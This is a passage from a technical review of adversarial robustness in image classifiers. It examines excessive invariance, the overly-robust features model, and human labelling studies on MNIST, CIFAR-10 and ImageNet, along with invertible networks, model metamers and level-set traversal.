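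Yang and colleagues attribute the loss on CIFAR-10 mainly to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the training images. Under attack, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images but 43.5% of the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped in several cases. With one TRADES setting on SVHN, it raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, and halved the steepness.

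The theorem counts an answer as correct if it matches the dataset label at the centre of the ball, so it doesn't settle whether the smooth classifier agrees with people between the collected images. For example, a training 8 might be altered by at most 0.3 per pixel so that people read it as a 3. The altered image is still within 0.3 of the original 8, but it is at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437 from every 3 in the training set, so a classifier built from the training digits by Yang and colleagues' formula must call it an 8. Their perfectly accurate classifier therefore has invariance-based adversarial examples wherever a change of at most 0.3 per pixel would make people relabel an image.

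Their measurements also show that separation depends little on what the images mean. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the average distance from an image to the nearest differently labelled one hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. They point out that the real labels give better separation, but 0.125 is still about four times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, so by their theorem a smooth classifier could fit the random labels robustly too.

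Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances come from collected images and that the full range of images might be less well separated. They note that some dogs may look like cats, but that standard datasets are clean and mostly leave such pictures out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that for real images it is generally intractable to check whether the underlying classes are separated strongly enough to guarantee a robust classifier. Tramèr and colleagues' objection would apply even if that check succeeded, because people can also label images that would never be collected naturally. Their objection is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, since a smooth model can be accurate on the dataset even if its smoothness makes it disagree with people about other images.

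### Why fitting is not enough

A network that fits its training images robustly may still do badly on new ones. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks whose output can never change by more than the image does, measured in l_2. One of them achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images for changes of size 1, but did much worse on test images. They also constructed a classification problem in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the data needed to learn a robust one grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

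The certified MNIST model generalised at a budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues infer that MNIST must contain overly-robust features, which are properties that predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the class for people. This follows almost by definition if any property of the image counts as a feature, because the model's own answer predicts the label of most test digits and survives changes of 0.4, even when those changes lead people to relabel the image. Explaining how a dataset comes to contain such a property is harder, so they built a small mathematical model to do it.

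### The overly-robust features model

In the model, an "image" is a list of d + 2 numbers and there are two classes, +1 and −1. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z&\text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\[2pt]-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\Big).$$

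The last d numbers are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k. The human label is O(x) = sign(x_1). Because x_1 is always 0.5 or −0.5, no l_infinity change smaller than 0.5 can flip this label.

The constant k controls how much noise the other features contain. Tramèr and colleagues use a large value, such as 100, for the full range of images that people can label. For the dataset, they replace k with 1 + α, where α is small. The smaller value represents sanitisation. People who assemble a dataset discard odd images and standardise the rest, which makes incidental properties less variable and therefore better predictors of the class. Each label in the dataset is also wrong with a small probability δ.

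Each of the last d features is nearly useless alone, but their sum divided by √d, called S here, has mean z and variance k however large d is. With α = 0.1, the features predict the human label this often:

| Feature | All images (k = 100) | Sanitised dataset (k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| sign of x_1 | 100% | 100% |
| sign of x_2 | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| sign of S | 54% | 83% |

In the sanitised dataset, x_2 is an excellent guide to the class. Among all images it is barely better than a coin toss.

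### How the ordinary classifier fails

The first result, Lemma 6, concerns the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues claim that it agrees with people at least 1 − δ of the time but that l_infinity changes of order 1/√d can reduce the agreement to zero. In their proof, the classifier adds up the features with fixed weights on x_1 and x_2 and weights of about 1/√d on each of the others. An attacker who shifts all d weak features by c/√d, each in the harmful direction, changes the total by about

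$$d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\times\frac{c}{\sqrt d}=c.$$

The total has a fixed typical size, so a large enough c reverses the answer. With more features, each shift can be smaller.

The proof has a gap. In the model as written, the label depends on the image only through x_1, and the label errors are random. The most accurate classifier is therefore sign(x_1), which gives the weak features no weight and withstands every change below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues added the label errors to stop classifiers from learning the human labels trivially, but the errors don't have that effect. They also mention an alternative that does, in which x_1 is a property that the classifier finds hard to learn, as the shape of a digit might be.

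Suppose the classifier can't use x_1 at all. With α = 0.1, the best rule it can form from the other features is approximately

$$\mathrm{sign}(3.04\,x_2+1.82\,S).$$

A typical image of class +1 has x_2 = 1 and S = 1, which gives a total of 4.86. Lowering every weak feature by 2.7/√d lowers S by 2.7 and the total by 4.91, so the classifier's answer changes. If d is 10,000, each weak feature changes by 0.027, far below the 0.5 needed to alter the human label. A shift of 0.052 would change the classifier's answer on more than 99% of images. The attack exploits the weak features, which had raised the classifier's accuracy only from 95.5% to 96.1%.

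The idea comes from an earlier model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The argument is sound there because the strong feature is unreliable and matches the class only, say, 95% of the time. Averaging the weak features, which have mean 3/√d and variance 1, gives over 99% accuracy, so an accurate classifier has to use them. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 6/√d, its mean becomes that of the other class, and a classifier that relies on the average then scores below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

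### How the robust classifier fails

The classifier in Lemma 7 outputs sign(x_2). Since x_2 is always 1 or −1, an l_infinity change of up to 0.99 cannot flip its sign, so the classifier keeps its 95.5% accuracy on the dataset under any such change.

The human label is much less stable. Lowering x_1 from 0.5 to −0.01, a change of 0.51, moves the image into the other class but doesn't change sign(x_2). This turns every image that the classifier had right into an invariance-based adversarial example. The classifier's output already differed from the human label on the remaining images. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can therefore reduce the classifier's agreement with human labels to zero, while its robust accuracy stays at 95.5%.

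Ignoring label errors, the two simple classifiers compare as follows:

| | sign(x_1) | sign(x_2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the dataset, no attack | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Agreement with people on all images (k = 100) | 100% | 50.5% |

Adversarial training favours x_1 when the budget is below 0.5. Above that, an attacker can reverse x_1, so training favours x_2. The test images come from the same sanitised collection as the training images, so x_2 predicts their labels just as well, and the test score doesn't reveal that the classifier has learnt the wrong property. Randomising x_2 during training would expose this error, which is the rationale for data augmentation as a remedy.

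The stated accuracy in Lemma 7 needs a small correction. The proof uses the probability that x_2 matches the true class, but the classifier's score depends on the dataset label, which is wrong with probability δ. The correct figure is

$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}{2}-\frac{\delta}{1+\alpha}\;\approx\;0.955-0.91\,\delta.$$

If 1% of the labels are wrong, accuracy is about 94.5%, just under the lemma's 95% bound. The lemma holds as stated when δ is below α²/2, which is 0.5% here. This correction doesn't affect the argument.

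A larger difficulty is that the two lemmas work best under different assumptions. If x_1 is easy to learn, the ordinary classifier follows every change in the human label and the over-robust one follows none, a sharper version of the MNIST result, but the ordinary classifier isn't fragile. If x_1 is impossible to learn, the ordinary classifier is fragile, but it also misses every change to x_1, just as sign(x_2) does. Real networks could fall in between, learning x_1 imperfectly and also relying on the weak features, but the published proofs don't cover that case. The model also doesn't explain why networks trained at budgets below 0.1 already agreed with people less often, because in the model, training at budgets that preserve the human label doesn't push a classifier to abandon a learnable x_1.

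### Bright pixels and brittle patterns

Tramèr and colleagues offer one candidate for x_2 in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. An 8 has a lot of ink, and MNIST digits are similar enough in size and stroke that the count is fairly predictive of an 8. It is presumably a poor clue across all the digits people can read, because a 1 drawn with a thick marker can contain more ink than an 8 drawn with a fine pen. The count is also very robust to l_infinity changes of up to 0.4 because, as with Binary-ABS's cut-off, only grey pixels can cross the threshold. Yet a change of that size is often enough to make people see a different digit.

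This is the reverse of a better-known explanation for ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes those to non-robust features, patterns that are highly predictive in the data but brittle and incomprehensible to people. In the toy model, these are x_3 to x_{d+2}. Non-robust and overly-robust features both help on test data, but neither defines the class for people. A network that relies on non-robust features changes its answer when the class hasn't changed, while relying on overly-robust features makes it miss real changes of class.

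Prach and Lampert found an example of brittle but useful patterns. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variable across the dataset. The components after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified about 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on only the first 16 components, which account for about 72% of the variation, fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of test images correctly. Patterns with large variation are the most likely to survive a large l_2 change. If they predict the class this poorly, overly-robust features may be much weaker in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, which would help explain why high robust accuracy at large budgets has been so hard to reach on photographs.

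The evidence for non-robust features is also more direct than the evidence for overly-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the label, and networks trained on them still classified ordinary images well. Tramèr and colleagues report no such experiment for overly-robust features, and they don't measure how well the bright-pixel count predicts an 8 or whether any network uses it. Even the account of non-robust features is disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use them and instead exploit blind spots specific to one network. Some invariance failures could likewise come from blind spots rather than from a predictive feature.

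### Do real networks switch to the wrong feature?

The toy model proves that a classifier can do better on a dataset by ignoring what defines the class. Experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training makes real networks do this, and the closest ones study the backgrounds of photographs. A background often predicts the object without defining it, much as x_2 predicts the class.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) begins by analysing a linear model with "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" features, which are only correlated with it. Under l_1 and l_2, adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features, because using more features forces an attacker to divide a limited perturbation among them. Under l_infinity, an attacker can perturb an extra feature without perturbing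 the others less, and reliance increased only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones. Tramèr and colleagues' model meets that condition, since x_2 is twice the size of x_1.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against l_2 attacks and ten against l_infinity attacks. In one test, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Switching to random backgrounds lowered accuracy more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten l_2 models but only five of the ten l_infinity models. For one l_2 network, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

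They also planted a feature of this kind in CIFAR-10 by giving most images in five of the classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurately the networks classified attacked test images with the same tints. This matches the toy model's prediction that a property irrelevant to people can raise robust accuracy as long as the test data share it.

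These experiments support the proposed mechanism more strongly for l_2 than for l_infinity, the norm used in the certified MNIST result. They also replace whole backgrounds instead of making changes within a budget, so they don't show that reliance on backgrounds causes invariance-based errors inside the ball. The effect may also depend on how strong the training is. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) re-examined the conclusion that adversarial training makes networks less reliable when such correlations change, and found counterexamples at smaller budgets.

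## Do attacks at standard budgets change human labels on natural photographs?

The failures described so far occur mainly on handwritten digits, at budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. Researchers use much smaller budgets for photographs. On CIFAR-10 the usual l_infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 per colour value, less than a tenth of the budget at which Zhang and colleagues certified their MNIST model.

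In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off on photographs but thought it was not yet visible, because nobody could train a model on photographs with more than negligible robustness. This explanation is incomplete, because in their MNIST results the l_infinity-PGD network was both fragile and too invariant at a budget of 0.4. To look for such failures on photographs, researchers first need to know whether changes within the budget can alter the human label.

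### Early signs on CIFAR-10

Panda and colleagues (2019) and Shaeiri and colleagues (2020) each proposed a defence meant to withstand changes of 32/255, four times the usual budget. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that both defences were already too invariant.

Tsipras and colleagues provided the evidence that 32/255 is too large. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255, then used its gradients to alter photographs by up to 0.125 per colour value (almost exactly 32/255). The results could often pass for pictures of another class. Mixing the original and altered pictures in different proportions gave a gradual transition between the two.

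They judged these pictures by eye. In an appendix, they add that changes this large can actually alter the class, which would make training against them impossible. "Impossible" was too strong even for their own experiments, because their "large" l_infinity budget for MNIST was 0.3, the same as their training budget, and Tramèr and colleagues later found digits within that budget whose human labels had changed.

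Besides their study of digits, Sharif and colleagues ran two studies on CIFAR-10, each with 99 participants and 100 photographs that Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified correctly. They attacked each photograph in two ways. Both attacks had to fool the network, but one maximized the picture's similarity to the original, as measured by SSIM, and the other minimized it. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

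| Photographs | Original label chosen, l_2 of 6 | Confidence | Original label chosen, l_infinity of 0.1 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 4.31 | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attacked, kept similar | 89% | 4.37 | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attacked, made dissimilar | 57% | 2.97 | 36% | 3.04 |

An l_infinity change of 0.1 is about 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite the result as evidence that changes of this size can reliably fool people. Most answers were indeed wrong, but the confidence ratings suggest that many participants were guessing. People who misread the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19, while those who saw the dissimilar photographs were much less sure. Some of the photographs may have been unrecognisable, which doesn't count as a changed label.

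The attack that kept the pictures similar is closer to a robustness test. Under l_infinity it still lowered human accuracy by 12 percentage points, but with a budget three times the usual one.

Distances between real photographs also don't show whether attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 change human labels. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the image halfway between the closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.106, or 27/255, from each. That is far outside the budget, so someone has to look at the attacked pictures to find out.

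### Robust accuracy at the usual budget

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept the original label on 45.8% of test photographs under PGD at the usual budget. By 2023, the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reached about 71%. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD.

Bartoldson and three colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised this to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a record at the time. Their network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, about seven in eight of them synthetic. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 93.68%.

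They also asked how far more computing power could take this approach. From more than 200 training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss under attack. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

$$\mathrm{loss}\approx\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The last term stays, however much anyone spends. To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

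$$\mathrm{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\times\mathrm{loss}.$$

A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, the plateau of about 90% they report. They estimate that approaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

The formula works well near the data. For the best model's own size, with a correction for the quality of its synthetic images, it predicts an accuracy of about 74%. The plateau is much less certain, because the straight line has to hold from 74% up to 90%, where there are no results to check it against. It also depends on perfect synthetic images. With images as good as those the researchers had, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the plateau drops to 84%. A second formula that they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52 even with perfect images, which corresponds to 87%. (All these accuracies are for a PGD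 attack that gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does.)

So the exact height of the plateau deserves little weight, and its cause is more useful to understand. One possible cause is that some attacked photographs no longer match their labels, in which case even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on them.

### Looking at the photographs the model missed

The best model misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test photographs before any attack and 2,629 after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people also classified the originals.

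On the attacked photographs, the people chose the original label about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 chose it 44% of the time. Each person did at least 21% worse than on the original photographs, and the average drop was 25%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked photograph as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. The invalid photographs fall into two groups:

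- In 39% of them, about 284 photographs, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The researchers call these "deceptive". In their main example, a horse has come to look like a different animal.
- The rest are "ambiguous", with no clearly visible object.

A human label changes in Tramèr and colleagues' sense only if people see another valid class. Only the deceptive photographs, 2.8% of the test set, are good candidates for this. Even this figure is uncertain, because a majority of three people can be just two, or 67%, which is slightly below the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for digits.

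There were also only three raters, and they were far from typical because they belonged to the team that had built the model, knew the dataset, and knew they were looking at attacked pictures. The researchers acknowledge that three is a small number and put some of the pictures into a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimates.

Still, this is much stronger evidence than the earlier studies gave. The images came from the standard test at the standard budget and weren't designed to mislead people, yet in some of them two or more people saw a different object. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had misled people with images made using networks without adversarial training, but mainly when the viewers had very little time, whereas the Livermore raters worked at their own pace.

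### How well would people do on the benchmark?

To compare people with the model, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the raters would have correctly classified all 7,371 photographs that the model got right. Adding the raters' average score on the other 2,629 gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack. If the average drop of 25% means percentage points, people classified about 89% of the originals correctly, so they would have misjudged roughly 300 of these photographs without the attack. That accounts for 3 of the 9.5 points by which the estimate falls short of 100%. Assuming that people would classify all of the other 7,371 photographs correctly has the opposite effect and raises the estimate, since people rarely get everything right. The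 raters also saw attacks on a model with 74% robust accuracy, whereas the plateau describes an unlimited model, for which AutoAttack would produce different images.

The researchers propose removing the invalid photographs from the benchmark, which changes the scores as follows:

| | All 10,000 photographs | The 9,273 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
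| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Both scores rise by about six points, and the difference between them hardly changes. Invalid photographs help explain why a score of 100% isn't possible, but not why the model does worse than people. On most of the photographs the model missed, at least one person could still confidently see the right object, or two raters agreed on it.

Using the shortened list to test other models would also be unfair. Every photograph on the removal list was an error for this model, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack builds its images using the outputs of the model under test. Against another network, it would alter the same photographs differently, perhaps leaving some of the 727 recognisable and making others unrecognisable. For a fair filter, people would have to judge a new set of images for every model.

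### A changed label is not yet a missed change

Whether the human label changes is one question, and whether a robust model ignores the change is another. Suppose that the original photograph shows a horse and the model classifies it correctly. After an attack within the budget, there are four simple cases:

| People now see | Model now answers | Counted in robust accuracy as | Agrees with people? |
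|---|---|---|---|
| horse | horse | correct | yes |
| horse | dog | error | no |
| dog | dog | error | yes |
| dog | horse | correct | no |

The second row is the familiar sensitivity-based example and the fourth is the invariance-based one. The deceptive photographs belong in the third row because people changed their answer and the model gave the same new answer. The model behaved as a good classifier should on these images, but its answers were marked wrong. Counting the 284 photographs as correct raises its score from 73.7% to about 76.5%.

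These photographs are therefore evidence that human labels change inside the ball at 8/255, but they can't show that the robust model is over-smooth. If anything, they show the model responding to changes that people also see. Any invariance-based examples would have to be altered versions of the other 7,371 photographs, on which the model kept the original label. The raters didn't look at those, and the estimate of human accuracy assumes that people would agree with the model on all of them. AutoAttack is also the wrong tool for finding such examples, because it searches for images that change the model's answer, and an invariance-based attack needs images that leave it unchanged.

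The benchmark would reward a model for moving from the third row to the fourth, where its answer is wrong.

For now, a classifier can raise its score only slightly by disagreeing with people. If 2.8% of photographs have a version within the budget that people assign to another class, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most about 97%. The ambiguous photographs don't lower this limit, because no answer is right for them and the classifier can keep its original one. A score of 73.71% is well below the limit, so unlike the certified MNIST model's 87%, it can be reached without disagreeing with people.

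The true limit may be much lower than 97%, however, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the model, and any change in human labels is a side effect. As with the hand-edited digits, someone trying to turn CIFAR-10 horses into dogs within 8/255 might succeed with many more than 284 photographs.

Training can produce the same kind of image. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker ten-step PGD attack used to train the network to the horse image from their main example. The result looks to people like a dog, a horse or something in between. Adversarial training would still label it a horse, so the mechanism suspected on digits could also operate on photographs at the standard budget. But this is a single picture from the test set, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. They don't report how often this happens during training or whether the trained network ignores more changes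 as a result.

### Larger photographs

Gaziv and colleagues showed that changes with an l_2 norm of 30 to ImageNet-sized photographs can make people report a different animal, chosen in advance, about 60% of the time. They call these nearby routes from one category to another "wormholes".

Several checks make it unlikely that the effect depends on the particular experimental set-up. Varying how long people saw the altered pictures, from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, made little difference to how often they abandoned the original category. The method also worked on pictures collected from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended animal 55% of the time. Random noise of the same l_2 size doesn't stop people recognising a picture, so the l_2 distance needed to change the human label is far smaller for many photographs than a test with random noise would suggest.

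However, an l_2 budget of 30 is ten times the standard one. Gaziv and colleagues describe 3 as the budget commonly used to train robust networks of this kind. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values, moves each value by about 20/255, while a change of size 3 moves each by about 2/255.

They also looked for the smallest budget at which people chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time. It was about 9 with the network trained at 3, which was the best guide, and about 11 with the network trained at 10. By this measure, even well-aimed changes have a noticeable effect only from around three times the common training budget. A different attack might succeed at a smaller budget, and people may start to doubt the original category before they settle on the new one. But these results give no reason to think that a ball of radius 3 around an ImageNet photograph often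 contains images that people would label differently.

For the network trained at 10, the training budget is about as large as the changes that begin to shift people's answers, which have sizes of 9 to 11. If some of those changes alter the label of a training photograph, adversarial training at that budget teaches the network the wrong answer. Gaziv and colleagues found that this network's perturbations disrupted people less, for a given size, than those of the network trained at 3. That might be an early sign of too much robustness, but it could have other causes. They also found no significant qualitative difference in how well the two networks matched people.

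The comparison between people and networks is evidence against excessive invariance. People needed about twice as large a change as a similar network did before they switched categories, so the network switched too early in the directions tested. But those directions were chosen because they most quickly changed the output of a network of the same kind, so the comparison doesn't show how the network responds in other directions.

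### Testing the other direction

A true invariance-based test on photographs would start from changes that people see and then check whether robust networks' predictions change too. None of these studies did that. Tsipras and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues, and Gaziv and colleagues all made their images using a network's own outputs or gradients. Tramèr and colleagues ran this kind of test, but they collected human labels only for digits. Their ImageNet pictures, such as the goldfinch that became a pineapple, illustrate distances, not how any model behaves.

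Running the deceptive CIFAR-10 photographs through other models could serve as a first test. Suppose a picture was made with one robust network and people call it a dog. If a second robust network classifies it as a horse, the picture is an invariance-based example for the second network. More raters could first confirm the new labels, and an ordinary network of the same design would provide the baseline.

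Such a test would probably find too few failures. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes made with one robust network also tend to alter the outputs of a second network trained the same way from a different random start. The second network might therefore classify an image as "dog" simply because it shares the first one's sensitivities. Frequent "horse" outputs would be good evidence of excessive invariance, but if they were rare, we would still know little about how the network responds to changes made without using any network.

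## Does adversarial training also make a network's internal features too invariant?

All the tests so far compare a model's final answer with the human label. A network computes that answer through many layers, and each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called internal features. If two images have the same features at one layer, they have the same features at every later layer, so the network gives them the same answer.

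Adversarial training appears to make a network's internal features less invariant, even though robust MNIST models often keep their answer when a change within the budget turns one digit into another. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) could easily make two images that look completely different to people but have nearly the same features in an ordinary network. This was much harder in adversarially trained networks.

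### What ordinary networks discard

Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown in 2018 how much ordinary networks ignore. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers serve as the class scores, and the rest don't affect the predicted class. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18.

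They then combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same 1,000 scores as the first. They could produce pictures with almost any content for any set of scores this way.

A standard ResNet-152 shows the same invariance, so the invertible design doesn't cause it. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted one image over 3,000 gradient steps until the network gave it nearly the same scores as another image, yet the two looked entirely different.

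Any classifier has to ignore some of the image, but the numbers this network ignored determine what people see. On MNIST, they contained enough information to recognise nearly every digit. A second classifier that used only those numbers got 0.34% of test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

### Why the usual loss allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much the numbers z reveal about the label y. If z_s stands for the scores and z_n for the ignored numbers, an invertible network satisfies

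$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

The vertical bar means "given": I(y; z_n | z_s) is what the ignored numbers add for someone who already knows the scores.

Suppose every training digit has one extra white pixel whose position reveals its class. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information. The pixel supplies all 3.3 bits, and so does the shape of the digit. If the scores use only the pixel, I(y; z_s) is already at its maximum, so cross-entropy training doesn't push the network to use the shape too, and the shape can stay among the ignored numbers.

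To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues propose lowering I(y; z_n). They train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to prevent this. They also add a loss term that encourages the scores and the ignored numbers to be independent. If the ignored numbers contain no information about the label, I(y; z_s | z_n) must equal I(y; x), so the scores have to include both the pixel and the shape. They prove that the scores then keep all the available label information when the data change, provided that the change doesn't make the ignored numbers informative, alone or in combination with the scores.

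With this loss, the error on ordinary test digits was 0.38%, practically unchanged. Swapping the ignored numbers now changed the style of a digit but not its class. The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, which Jacobsen and colleagues take to mean that most of the label information had gone. But that classifier still identified 72% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing, so the trained network is far from meeting the proof's assumption that the ignored numbers contain no information about the label.

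They also tested networks on digits with planted clues. One training set had the telltale pixel, which they removed from the test images. Another gave each class its own background texture, which they shuffled at test time. The error rates on the changed test images were:

| Planted clue | ResNet, usual loss | Invertible network, usual loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
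| Texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvements, of about 38 and 28 percentage points, compare the last column with the ResNet. On the same architecture, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. That is still a large effect, but even the better network misclassified a third of the digits when a single pixel was missing.

None of these networks were adversarially trained. The experiments show that ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from being insensitive to the features that define a class, but they don't test whether adversarial training increases or reduces this insensitivity.

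### Matching the features of another image

Engstrom and colleagues made that comparison. They used the features in the last layer before the class scores, written R(x). Starting from a source image x₁, they looked for a change δ that would give it the features of an unrelated target image x₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

In an ordinary ResNet-50, gradient descent brought the source image's features close to the target's while the picture still looked like the source. In a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l_2 budget of 3, the picture came to resemble the target. This happened whether gradient descent started from different source images or from random noise, and even when the target belonged to a class the network had never been trained on. The robust network's better features came with lower accuracy, 57.9% on ImageNet compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

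A second test limited how far the picture could move from the source. For each limit, Engstrom and colleagues measured the remaining distance between the picture's features and the target's, divided by the length of the target's feature vector. The ordinary network's features came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the training budget. They infer that images may need to look alike to have similar features in a robust network, and that this is more than a side effect of robustness near each training image.

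The second test is biased, however, because it searches close to x₁ and so mostly measures sensitivity, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. The ordinary network's altered source shows excessive sensitivity when compared with x₁ and excessive invariance when compared with x₂. An invariance-based attack would instead search near x₂ for a picture that people label differently.

A failed search also doesn't prove that no matching picture exists. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) offer some independent support in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*. They trained a simple generator to rebuild images from a network's features, and it did so better from robust features than from ordinary ones. But a generator trained on photographs also learns what photographs look like, so good reconstructions don't rule out unnatural images with the same features.

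### Metamers

Engstrom and colleagues judged their pictures by eye, while Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested how well people could recognize similar images. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a viewer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same features in a network as a natural image.

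To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues record the features of a natural image at a chosen layer. They start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until its features at that layer match. The later layers then match too, including the final answer. They keep a metamer only if the network gives both images the same class and their features match much more closely, by three measures, than those of random pairs of natural images. Because the search starts from noise, anything recognisable in the result must come from the features.

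People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper, and it was close to chance (about 6%) at the last layers. Many of the metamers from those layers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as easily as the originals. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

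Adversarial training helped. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this work, reports that people found the metamers of robust networks substantially easier to recognise. But for every network that Feather and colleagues tested, whatever its training, people recognised late-layer metamers much less often than natural images. Some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable without making it more robust.

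Most of these images would not count as invariance-based adversarial examples even without a size limit, because people don't see another valid class in them. Metamers show that a network and a person ignore different things, but not that the network overlooks the difference between a 3 and a 5.

### Changing the picture while the answer stays the same

Another method, which Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) call level-set traversal in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moves a source photograph towards a target photograph of another class. It avoids any movement that would lower the network's confidence in the source class. The name refers to a level set, which is a set of images that all receive the same confidence for a class.

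Let Δx be the difference between the target and the current image, and g the gradient of the loss for the source class. Each step removes the part of Δx that lies along g and moves a fraction η of what remains:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta\left(\Delta x-\frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right).$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, with Δx = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2), so only the second pixel affects the loss. The formula subtracts 2g = (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0), so the image moves towards the target in the first pixel only. Small steps in this direction hardly change the confidence. A small extra push towards higher confidence corrects for the curvature of the loss, and the walk stops if the confidence drops too far below its starting value.

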